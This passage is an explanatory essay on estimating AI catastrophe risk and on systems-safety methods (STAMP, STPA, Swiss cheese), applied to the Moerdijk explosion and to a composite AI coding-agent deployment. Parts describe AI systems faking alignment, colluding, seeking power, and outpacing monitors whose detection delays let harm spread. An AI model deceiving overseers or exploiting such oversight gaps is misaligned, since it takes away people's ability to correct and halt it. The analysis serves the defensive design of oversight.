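The correction is needed only if the original estimates were not truly conditional. Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance that oversight works given that the plateaus and alignment have failed. Answering means imagining a world with powerful, misaligned AI, ruling out every oversight method that relies on aligned AI, and judging what remains. If the answer is still 50%, it already allows for the overlap, and reducing it to 25% would count the overlap twice. Grossi accepts the formula, so the correction applies to someone who gives 50% for oversight in general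 and forgets the condition, which is easy to do.

Grossi's numbers also conflict. The argument assumes that alignment guarantees the kind of oversight that depends on it, so this oversight must have the same probability as alignment, 0.5. The calculation gives it 0.25. If it were 0.5, and oversight as a whole were still 0.5, the methods that do not need alignment would add nothing to that total. Oversight would then add no protection, and the chance of destruction would be 12.5%.

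Grossi has a better case against using even odds to represent ignorance. If we add a catch-all layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, and give it 50% too, the risk halves from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk is 0.39%. With the same professed ignorance, we can get answers from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending only on how we divide up the possibilities. So 6.25% has no special status as a neutral starting point. This does not refute Cappelen and colleagues, who present even odds as the view of a moderate optimist.

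### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers who rely on defence in depth need to know which of their techniques share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times, but if their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time. That is ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

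Dung and Mai then examine seven existing or proposed techniques. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and the process then trains stronger ones on the results. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

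For each technique, Dung and Mai ask whether any of seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| AI systems pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
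| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

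The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but they cost so much that private companies are unlikely to adopt them, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, since each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if good behaviour did not carry over from training.

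Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than experiments. In places, their discussion is more critical than their table. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write that the AI systems working on its subtasks may be prone to both. A larger problem is that the table cannot supply the numbers for the chain rule, because it records that a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques that share five weaknesses might be safer together than two that share one, if that one is much more likely to occur. The table is more useful for deciding what to test. It also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which developers could add to any of the seven techniques.

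### Layers that change one another

One barrier can change how well another works, even if they share no cause of failure. Suppose the approvers would miss 1 risky command in 10 if they worked alone, but miss 1 in 5 with the permission check in place, because they trust it and read less carefully. Without the check, the agent would delete live data 2.5 times a year. With it, the agent would do so 0.5 times a year, assuming the two barriers fail independently. The check stops nine-tenths of risky commands but reduces deletions by only four-fifths, because it makes the approvers less careful.

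Cappelen and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a successful safeguard prevents a later one. In their scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research. By 2040 developers have built a system that the old technology cannot stop, and it destroys humanity. The shock of losing the city might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest working harder to turn any accidents and near misses into effective policy, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

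The influence can also run the other way, as Grossi points out. A frightening accident might lead governments to attempt a ban, and AI research would lose its funding. If somebody built a powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it would be out of date. Grossi sees a precedent in nuclear power, where accidents slowed the development of new reactors and left countries running older, less safe ones. Both stories are speculative, but they show that "the ban failed" is too vague a condition for the chain rule. The chance that oversight works may be quite different if governments never tried a ban than if they tried one for ten years and gave up, and anyone choosing a policy needs both probabilities.

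Some hazards also adapt. An attacker can learn from failed attempts, as in the phishing example, and can look for the weakest part of a defence. A capable AI system with conflicting goals might look for it too. A barrier's failure rate is an average over the cases it has met so far, but an adversary does not choose cases at random. In the example with easy and hard requests, 3.3% of all requests get past both barriers, but 6.5% of the hard ones do. An attacker who sent only hard requests would roughly double the joint failure rate without weakening either barrier. If the attacker sent twenty, there would be a 74% chance that at least one succeeded, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures.

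This makes the last factor in the survival calculation especially hard to estimate. Oversight matters most when alignment has failed, and Cappelen and colleagues note that AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be much harder to control. Tests on cooperative models therefore don't measure how well oversight would work when it matters most. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve for changed conditions, which would at least give developers an alternative if a measured failure rate stopped being reliable.

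### When multiplication understates the risk

Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers six premises about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. The probability of each premise assumes the earlier premises are true.

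| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
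| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith published it in 2021, and a year later put the overall risk above 10%.

Carlsmith discusses several objections to this method, some of which come from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". One objection is that people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, so their later estimates may be too low. For example, anyone who thinks that the first two premises have since come true should set both to 100%, which raises the product to 9.9%, but should also ask whether learning this changes their estimates for the other four. Another objection is that adding premises lowers the result. A cautious person who never goes above 80% will get at most 26% from six premises and 7% from twelve, even if the twelve are only the same argument in smaller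 steps. Carlsmith answers that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do have many preconditions. An appendix to the report repeats the argument with fewer premises as a check.

By contrast, Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* argues that taking uncertainty about the premises into account moves most of the probability towards low risk. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 90% or 10%, independently of the others. The median product is then 0.07%, but the average is 1.6%, the same as if each premise were given 50%. Someone who has to act on a single probability needs the average. It would be higher if the uncertainties were linked, so that when one premise deserved a high probability, the others tended to as well. This is the same effect that made both of the company's barriers fail together on hard requests.

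The remaining objection is that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. Carlsmith agrees. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident. In a fault tree, AND gates would join the six premises into a single route to the top event, and an OR gate would combine that route with others. Carlsmith adds only a percentage point or two for power-seeking routes outside the premises. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a route in which no AI system has to seize power. Smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The same gradual damage could weaken several of society's defences at once.

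In a separate commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung proposes using Carlsmith's method for a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe and Cappelen and colleagues' method for an upper bound. Carlsmith lists the steps to a catastrophe, so any missing route makes his estimate too low, while Cappelen and colleagues list the ways to survive, so any missing way makes theirs too high. Dung's example of a missing way to survive is a world where many powerful, misaligned AI systems keep one another in check. A catch-all layer would make the list logically complete, but nobody can estimate the chance of a story they have not thought of. The bounds hold only if the individual estimates are right, but if the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

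Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. The list may miss a reason, but it probably covers most of them. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have plenty of experience with parties and none of living alongside extremely powerful AI.

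Dung's check is also harder to apply than it sounds. Carlsmith's later estimate of over 10% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, even though it covers only the years to 2070 and the 6.25% covers thousands of years. The two estimates do not strictly conflict, because Carlsmith counts permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues exclude cases in which AI rules but leaves people free in their private lives.

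## Why do systems theorists call safety emergent, and does the argument hold?

Engineers who multiply the failure rates of barriers assume that harm gets through because something failed. Leveson argues that losses increasingly happen while every component does what its designers intended. Her argument has four steps:

1. Safety depends on context and interaction. A valve may be dangerous only in combination with other equipment in the plant.
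2. Components can therefore all work as designed and still produce a loss together.
3. It follows that making the components reliable is neither necessary nor sufficient for making the system safe.
4. Engineers should therefore treat safety as a problem of controlling the whole system's behaviour, and not only of preventing failures.

Leveson illustrates the second step with two landing accidents. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until sensors indicate a landing. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 skidded on a film of water, and the software registered it as still airborne. The reversers did not respond to the pilots' command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. At Moscow in 2012, a Tu-204 touched down so gently in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The pilots assumed that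 the reversers were deploying and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. In both cases the software followed its rules, so more reliable software with the same rules would have behaved the same way.

The third step depends on what "reliable" means. Leveson calls a component reliable if it does what its specification requires. The two landings show that such reliability is not enough for safety. It is not always necessary either, since a database agent that crashes whenever someone asks it to delete a file is unreliable but deletes nothing. Some components do have to be reliable, such as an aircraft's wings in flight. Leveson accepts this and says that engineers still have to control component failures along with everything else.

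The fourth step does not follow logically from the third. An engineer could accept the first three steps and keep using fault trees, adding events that are not failures, such as "the software registers a landed aircraft as airborne". AND and OR gates allow such events. Leveson's better argument is practical. Asking how each component on a list could fail gives an engineer no particular reason to think of that event, but asking what information the software has about the aircraft does.

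### STAMP

Users of STAMP start with constraints, which are limits on the system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller is a person, program or organisation that enforces a constraint. Each controller has a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. The controller uses this model to choose actions that change the process, and feedback from the process updates the model. At Warsaw the pilots and the software were both controllers, and their process models conflicted. At Moscow the pilots' own process model was also wrong, because they received no timely feedback that the reversers were still closed.

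Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* lists four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may give a command that leads to a hazard, fail to give a necessary one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon. Analysts can look for these before an accident with STPA, or afterwards with a related method called CAST.

The controllers form a hierarchy like Rasmussen's stack, from operators up to regulators, and each level controls the one below. Leveson adds a second hierarchy for the people who design and build the system. She also objects that Rasmussen tied his model to a chain of events.

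Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include culture, insurance, the law and individual self-interest. She writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. If anything that could have prevented an accident counts as a control, her claim is true by definition, and no accident could count against it. STAMP is therefore hard to test as a theory of why accidents happen, and we can only judge it by what its users find.

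STAMP also lacks a numerical measure of risk, because Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. An analyst who uses this definition can say that a control is weak but, unlike the company with the database agent, cannot calculate that one repair would prevent more losses than another.

### The explosion at Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant's Unit 4800 after replacing its catalyst, pellets that speed up a chemical reaction. They had to soak the new pellets by passing liquid ethylbenzene and nitrogen gas through two reactors, then warm the reactors. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the pellets.

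Leveson reconstructs the physical events from the Dutch Safety Board's report. The nitrogen flow was too low and the ethylbenzene flow to the second reactor was unstable, so some pellets stayed dry. As the unit warmed up, ethylbenzene began to react with barium chromate in the pellets. The liquid carried heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry ones grew hotter until a second reaction, with copper oxide, released gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

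At 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. A temperature alarm sounded at 22:48, and the reactor exploded that same minute. The blast and burning pellets injured two people working nearby, and debris landed 800 metres away.

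Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the reactor collapsed. The relief valves could not cope because nobody had designed them for a runaway reaction. The control system's behavior fits this conclusion less well. It had reset itself after a first high-level alarm earlier that night but, for reasons the Safety Board could not explain, it did not reset after the second, so the outlet stayed closed. In her original analysis, Leveson said that someone should examine the software closely. In her 2026 article, she lists the missing reset among the things the designers had decided not to provide. If the software was supposed to reset and did not, one protection did not work as designed. Moerdijk would still support her argument, because the sensors and relief valves were inadequate by design, but it would no longer be a pure case of an accident without failures.

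With hindsight, the operators made serious mistakes. They increased the heating at 21:28, left the gas outlet closed and did not stop the process. Leveson asks why these decisions seemed right to them. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had restarted the unit after a catalyst change, which happens only every three or four years. The plant's safety report required experienced operators for the job. The control system automated only normal production, so the operators had to balance several linked flows by hand. They expected alarms and fluctuations during a restart. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the unit was warming up too slowly.

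Following the design would not have been enough to prevent the accident. The designers had specified 475 kilograms of nitrogen an hour, and the actual flow was 240. Shell worked out afterward that the reactor needed about 1,700, so operators who followed the design exactly would have supplied little more than a quarter of the nitrogen required.

Some of the causes lay with management. Operators wrote the work instructions for each restart by revising the previous set, because they could not understand the designers' manual. Over the years, these revisions dropped both the nitrogen flow and the maximum heating rate of 30°C an hour, and on the night of the explosion the operators chose 50°C. Shell's engineering division had approved the instructions despite these omissions. The belief that ethylbenzene was harmless came from a 1977 test, which nobody had repeated even though the catalyst's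 composition had since changed. In 2010, a Shell plant of the same design at Nanhai, in China, had a runaway reaction during heating but did not explode, partly because the gas outlet opened in time. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. Managers at Moerdijk judged safety mainly by the number of leaks, which was falling.

Regulators rated Moerdijk the most hazardous of the 72 major-hazard companies in its province, but also gave it one of the highest scores for safety management. Companies with high scores were considered to need less supervision, so inspectors had fewer chances to find faults that would have lowered the score. In five years they examined only once how the plant identified hazards, rated it "moderate", and did not return to check for improvement.

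Leveson partly blames Shell's use of bow-ties, which she considers too simple for modern plants. But Shell's procedure called for bow-ties only where the company rated the risk as high, and it rated Unit 4800 as low. Nobody would have drawn a bow-tie for the reaction there, so one could hardly have misled anyone about it. An STPA team might have asked what would happen if the operators' beliefs about the process were wrong, and this might have led someone to test the new catalyst. But the team would have had to consider a possibility that Shell's engineers and managers thought unimaginable.

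Most of Leveson's facts about management and regulators come from the Safety Board, whose report she describes as written from a failure point of view. She had to guess at parts of Shell's control structure. She mainly adds questions that the board left open, such as why the unit had no emergency stop button and why managers assigned inexperienced operators to the restart.

### Where systems theorists disagree

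Perrow would probably have recognised Moerdijk as a normal accident. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect, as the liquid protection affected the gas. The other is tight coupling, meaning that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions. He also thought that these systems need incompatible kinds of management, because tight coupling requires central control and complexity requires local discretion. He recommended abandoning some technologies, including nuclear power.

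High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to be complex and tightly coupled yet have very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, backups, close attention to small errors and letting whoever had the relevant expertise take charge in an emergency. If they are right, an organisation can be centralised in routine work and decentralised in a crisis, which would answer Perrow's argument that it cannot be both.

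Good safety records do not settle this dispute, because Perrow expected such accidents to be rare. An organisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one.

Leveson disagrees with both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists. Like Perrow, she traces accidents to interactions, but she thinks engineers can usually predict and control those interactions. She accuses high-reliability theorists of confusing reliability with safety. This is partly a dispute about words, since they generally use "reliability" to mean an organisation's success in avoiding catastrophes. They disagree more substantially about where responsibility for safety should lie. According to Leveson, the panel that investigated the Texas City refinery explosion found that BP had treated safety as a local responsibility and that this had contributed to the accident. She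 says high-reliability theorists promote this practice.

Rasmussen emphasised slow change. In his account, cost pressure on companies and workers' efforts to avoid excessive workloads together push everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Each step seems harmless because nothing goes wrong. The Moerdijk work instructions fit this account well, because people had shortened them to focus on what they thought was essential. Rasmussen wanted to make the boundary visible to the people approaching it. Leveson's constraints and feedback serve much the same purpose, and she differs from him less than from the others.

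Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust their work to the circumstances, and that these adjustments usually produce good results but also lead to the accidents that FRAM traces. He therefore recommends studying what goes right as well as what goes wrong. At Moerdijk, managers expected operators to adjust the nitrogen at their own discretion during heating, so an ordinary adjustment did contribute to the explosion.

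Leveson rejects this approach. She argues that a run of successes shows only that people's methods work in the conditions they have already met, and makes them overconfident about other conditions. In her view, variation matters only when it takes the system outside safe limits, and designers should prevent ordinary variation from doing so.

In an earlier paper, Leveson also attacks Hollnagel's claims that sociotechnical systems are not decomposable and that the causes of emergent outcomes are "elusive rather than real". She replies that causes can be both elusive and real, and that in 40 years she has hardly ever seen an accident that known processes could not explain. Her reading is ungenerous, since in another passage she quotes, Hollnagel says that a different kind of explanation is still possible. He may mean only that a brief combination of normal adjustments leaves no broken part for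 investigators to find. That is plausible, but the causes would still be real, even if they were hard to find.

### Three claims about emergence

Some of these disagreements arise because "emergent" can mean three different claims. The weakest is that safety is relational, meaning that a thing is safe or unsafe only in combination with other things. This is clearly true, since ethylbenzene was safe with the catalyst Shell tested in 1977 but dangerous with the one it used in 2014. Bow-tie users can accept this claim without changing their method, because the same liquid could appear on one plant's diagram and not on another's.

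A stronger claim is that nobody can predict a system's safety by studying its parts alone. Leveson contrasts the weight of an aircraft, which engineers can find by adding up the weights of its parts, with gridlock, which they cannot predict by inspecting cars. She says that analysing parts separately works only if four assumptions hold:

- each part operates independently;
- each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole;
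- there are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions;
- analysts can examine interactions two at a time.

The second assumption would not hold if the approvers in the database company read less carefully because they trusted the permission check. Testing the approvers alone would not reveal this effect.

Leveson's claim that safety cannot be determined from the components alone holds if "alone" is taken literally. Traffic engineers can simulate gridlock from rules for individual drivers if they also know the road layout and how drivers react to one another. Emergence in Leveson's sense is therefore a reason to study connections as well as parts, and a fault tree already shows connections. At Moerdijk, the unit had recovered from a high-level alarm earlier in the evening, and Nanhai had survived a runaway reaction in which the gas outlet opened in time. The Moerdijk explosion needed both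 a runaway and a closed outlet, which an engineer could join with an AND gate. The hard part was realising beforehand that they belonged on the same diagram. The claim is therefore an objection to checking components one at a time, or to putting only failures on a bow-tie, but it does not show that causal diagrams cannot represent the interactions.

Leveson rejects the strongest claim, that a sociotechnical system cannot be decomposed at all, and her own method depends on dividing a system into controllers and levels. More usefully, the economist Herbert Simon argued in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods the parts affect one another only through their overall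 states, not their internal details.

Simon's example was heat in a building. Suppose thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A temperature difference between two cubicles halves every ten minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, the difference between the cubicles has fallen to 1/64 of its original value, but the difference between the rooms is still 93% of its original value. An engineer predicting temperatures in one room over the next hour can therefore ignore the other room. Over two days, the difference between the rooms falls to about 4%, so the engineer has to include both rooms but can represent each by its average temperature.

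Near-decomposability suggests when it is safe to study a plant in pieces. The connections between the pieces have to be weak and stay weak in an emergency. At Moerdijk, keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it were compatible aims in normal production and conflicted only when both liquid and gas were building up. The study period also has to be short compared with slow changes such as drift in the catalyst's composition. Even a perfect analysis of one evening's restart would have missed the reaction if it relied on the 1977 test result.

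Designers can also make a system more decomposable. A single pump fed both of Unit 4800's reactors through connected pipes, so adjusting one flow could disturb the other. Shell's investigators had recommended reassessing that design after the Nanhai incident, but apparently nobody did. Separate pumps would have weakened the connection, a change that Perrow's analysis would also support.

### Replies from defenders of the older models

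Reason's defenders say that critics have misread the Swiss cheese model. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) summarises a reply that Reason published in 2006 with two colleagues, one of whom, Hollnagel, is also among the model's critics. Reason and his colleagues describe an accident as an unlikely combination of factors from different levels of a system, and say they never intended the slices to represent events in chronological order or the model to serve as a detailed method of analysis.

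This answers the criticism that the model leaves out management, since the model included organisational weaknesses from the start. It is a weaker answer to the criticism about interaction, because the picture shows that several holes lined up, but not that one budget cut made all of them or that a good inspection score led to fewer inspections.

Reason also doubted that investigators should always look further back. Groeneweg and van Dijk (2011), in *Is de slingerbeweging te ver doorgeslagen?*, quote his 1997 warning that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place. At Moerdijk one distant cause, the 1977 test, was essential to the explanation. Others, such as limited money for regulators, are also present at many plants that never explode, so they do little to explain why this reactor exploded, though they may well be worth correcting.

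Defenders of causal diagrams have a more technical reply about feedback. A diagram whose arrows never form a loop can still represent one if it repeats each variable at successive times. Suppose a hot spot is x degrees hotter than its surroundings. In each minute, the reaction adds 10% of x, while the liquid removes 15% of x if the pellets are wet and 2% if they are dry. These figures are invented, and a real reaction would speed up as it got hotter. Then

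x(t + 1) = 0.95 x(t) if the pellets are wet, and x(t + 1) = 1.08 x(t) if they are dry.

After half an hour, the excess heat has fallen to about a fifth of its original value in the wet pellets and grown tenfold in the dry ones. The diagram has an arrow from x at each minute to x at the next, and an arrow from wetness to every copy of x after the first. It represents a feedback loop even though no arrow points backwards in time. It also shows how the same reaction can be harmless or disastrous depending on the liquid around it.

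This reply works for causal diagrams in general but not for the ordinary bow-tie, which has no repeated variables. To represent half an hour of one hot spot, an engineer would need 31 copies of x and would already have to know about the loop. A loop on a STAMP diagram is much more compact, but it does not show whether the heat will grow or die away unless someone adds the numbers.

Underwood and Waterson tested the Swiss cheese model on the derailment of a passenger train near Grayrigg in north-west England on 23 February 2007, which killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 people. The bars that held a set of movable rails in position had failed one after another. Five days before the derailment, a manager who had volunteered to combine two inspections, partly because staff and time on the track were short, forgot to inspect those rails. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed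 the omission, and the records showed the inspection as complete.

Underwood and Waterson analysed the official report of the accident with three methods: one that Australian transport investigators had developed from the Swiss cheese model, Rasmussen's AcciMap (which shows causes at each level of his stack), and STAMP. They then asked whether each method covered the system's structure, the relationships between its parts and its behaviour over time. All three did, so Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model can support systems thinking. STAMP covered feedback and the reasons for managers' decisions more explicitly, but it took about twice as long and spread its results over several documents, while the other two methods each produced a single chart.

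The comparison is fairly weak evidence for the older model, because it covered one accident and the same two researchers applied the methods and judged the results. They did not measure whether any of the methods would lead to better safety recommendations. The Australian investigators had already modified Reason's model, and Underwood and Waterson followed them in adding a further level for the regulator. They regard the changes as additions to Reason's ideas, not replacements, but a critic could say that the Swiss cheese model did well only after it had been turned into a systems model. Underwood and Waterson also warn that investigators who stick rigidly to the Australian format may overlook missing feedback, because the format has no instruction to look for it.

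## What does a systems analysis of an AI deployment look like?

AI companies use their own models as coding agents, which write and run software for their engineers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined such an agent with three systems methods. They used STPA to look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and FRAM to look for ordinary variations in people's work that could combine into an accident. They also used STECA, a relative of STPA for systems at the planning stage, to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

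Carlucci and colleagues study a composite company, based on published documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on laws in California and the European Union, and on research into controlling AI. An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs the code, and the engineer submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. Automated tests, another AI model and a human reviewer check the request before the change takes effect. A monitoring system, also built on AI models, reads records of the agent's sessions and passes a few of them to human staff. The company also restricts which systems the agent can reach.

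The question is how this company could lose control despite these safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployments in time to prevent serious harm.

### Why not a bow-tie?

Carlucci and colleagues decided against using bow-ties, fault trees and event trees. They argue that these diagrams trace harm to the failure of individual parts, and so miss dangerous interactions between working parts. They also argue that the diagrams need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They also rejected numerical risk models, because there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are still immature.

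The argument about failures is weaker than the argument about triggering events, because an engineer can put an event on a fault tree even if nothing has failed. When an agent deletes a live database, the top event happens at a particular moment. A company might instead lose control of its code over a year, as reviewers read less carefully, the agent collects permissions, and old versions become harder to restore. An engineer could choose a threshold, such as the first day the company could not undo the past week's changes within 24 hours, and draw a bow-tie around that. But somebody would have to justify the threshold and measure it, and most of the threats on the left of the diagram would be slow trends, not events.

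Carlucci and colleagues compared their findings only with what tests of the model alone would reveal. They did not draw a bow-tie of the same company, so we don't know how much one would have missed.

### STPA in four steps

An STPA begins with losses and hazards. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as losing anything stakeholders value, such as a life, a mission or a reputation. A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a system state that would lead to a loss in the worst-case environment, even if it would not in others. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is part of the environment, because the engineers cannot control it. A state that the system needs to do its job is not a hazard either, so "aircraft in flight" is not one, even though it could lead to a loss. For the same reason, a database agent's ability to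 delete data would not be a hazard in an STPA, although it is one on a bow-tie.

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, including the loss of company secrets and of human control over the code or infrastructure. They then list eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use, and an agent working faster than people can detect problems and intervene.

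Analysts derive a constraint from each hazard by stating its opposite. Here, the safeguards must always match the model. If they don't, a second constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the agent. If the mismatch has already caused harm, a third requires the company to halt the agent, check everything the agent did and repair the damage. The study has three constraints for each hazard, 24 in total.

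Leveson and Thomas recommend linking every hazard to the losses it could cause, so that analysts can rank their findings by the losses involved. The links are little help with ranking here, because Carlucci and colleagues marked 37 of the 48 possible links between their eight hazards and six losses. All eight hazards could damage the company's reputation. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how likely or severe the outcomes were, and they left the ranking to analysts inside the companies.

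The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The composite company has three controllers. A safety oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. An engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The third controller is the agent itself, which controls the codebase by writing code and running commands.

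Leveson and Thomas start with what a controller has to do, then work out what feedback it needs. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes have to pulse when the aircraft skids, so the brake controller needs feedback that can reveal a skid, such as wheel speeds. Similarly, an oversight team that has to stop a harmful agent needs to know what the agent is doing in time to stop it. An arrow on the diagram means only that a route for commands or feedback exists. Analysts do not assume that the information arrives or that anyone obeys.

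In the third step, analysts check each command for the four kinds of unsafe control action. The results for the oversight team's command to stop the agent are as follows.

| Type of unsafe control action | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent produces harmful output and the team does not stop it |
| Giving the command | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
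| Giving it at the wrong time | The team stops the agent after the harmful output has appeared |
| Continuing it for the wrong length of time | Does not apply, because stopping is a single act |

Leveson and Thomas say every entry must include the circumstances, since a command that was always unsafe would not belong in the design. Carlucci and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions across seven commands. They give two reasons why stopping an agent that is behaving normally can be unsafe. The agent may be halfway through an operation and leave the system in a corrupted state, and a false alarm may make people slower to give or obey the next stop command.

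The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could still fail to prevent harm. Carlucci and colleagues used four questions:

- Could the controller make a bad decision despite having correct information?
- Could the information be wrong, late or missing?
- Could a correct command fail to reach its target?
- Could the command arrive but not have the expected effect?

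They used a language model to answer these questions for every unsafe control action, which produced about 250 scenarios. They checked the scenarios, found most too detailed to use, and had the model group them into 35 general types. These include an engineer who trusts the agent because it has done well before, a team that assumes another team is dealing with the problem, and a warning that nobody sees among hundreds of routine ones.

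### A correct decision that comes too late

The study's main STPA example is an oversight team that rightly decides to stop an agent but stops it only after the harm has occurred. Suppose the agent is working on a day-long task and makes a faulty change to shared settings at 14:00. Other software picks up the settings at 14:20. A human reviewer receives the alert at 14:30, which matches the 30-minute delay OpenAI reported for its own monitoring. Company procedure requires a manager's approval, which takes until 14:50, and the stop command then works immediately.

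Everyone has followed the procedure and every component has done what its designers intended. The company is safe only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm spreads.

In this invented case, the left side is 50 minutes and the right side is 20 minutes. A faster stop command would make no difference. Even if the manager approved at once, the team would still be ten minutes late, so the company would have to detect the change sooner or delay its effect. Carlucci and colleagues state their constraint less clearly. They require the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed.

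A careful bow-tie user might also find this problem by timing how long the barrier takes to detect, decide and act. But the diagram doesn't require this check, and a stop button that passes its monthly test would probably be marked green, whereas an STPA analyst has to fill in a column for commands that come too late.

The choice of controllers, hazards and boundaries depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues present their analysis as one defensible version and accept that other people with the same documents would plausibly have chosen differently. They deliberately kept it simple and modelled the whole oversight organisation as one controller, so their STPA would not reveal a disagreement between the people who monitor the agent and the people who can stop it.

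### Gaps in the published plans

STECA, which Cody Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis, requires a concept of operations, a document that describes who will control a planned system and how. AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the law and the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports. They identified 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. For each relationship, they recorded who acts, what they act on and what feedback they get. Where the sources did not specify one of these, the analysts recorded the gap instead of guessing.

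This produced about 50 findings. The published material has plenty of detail about monitoring, code review and restrictions on the agent, and the findings there mostly concern whether these controls are fast enough or have enough staff. It has much less about who is in charge of them. Four activities have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models;
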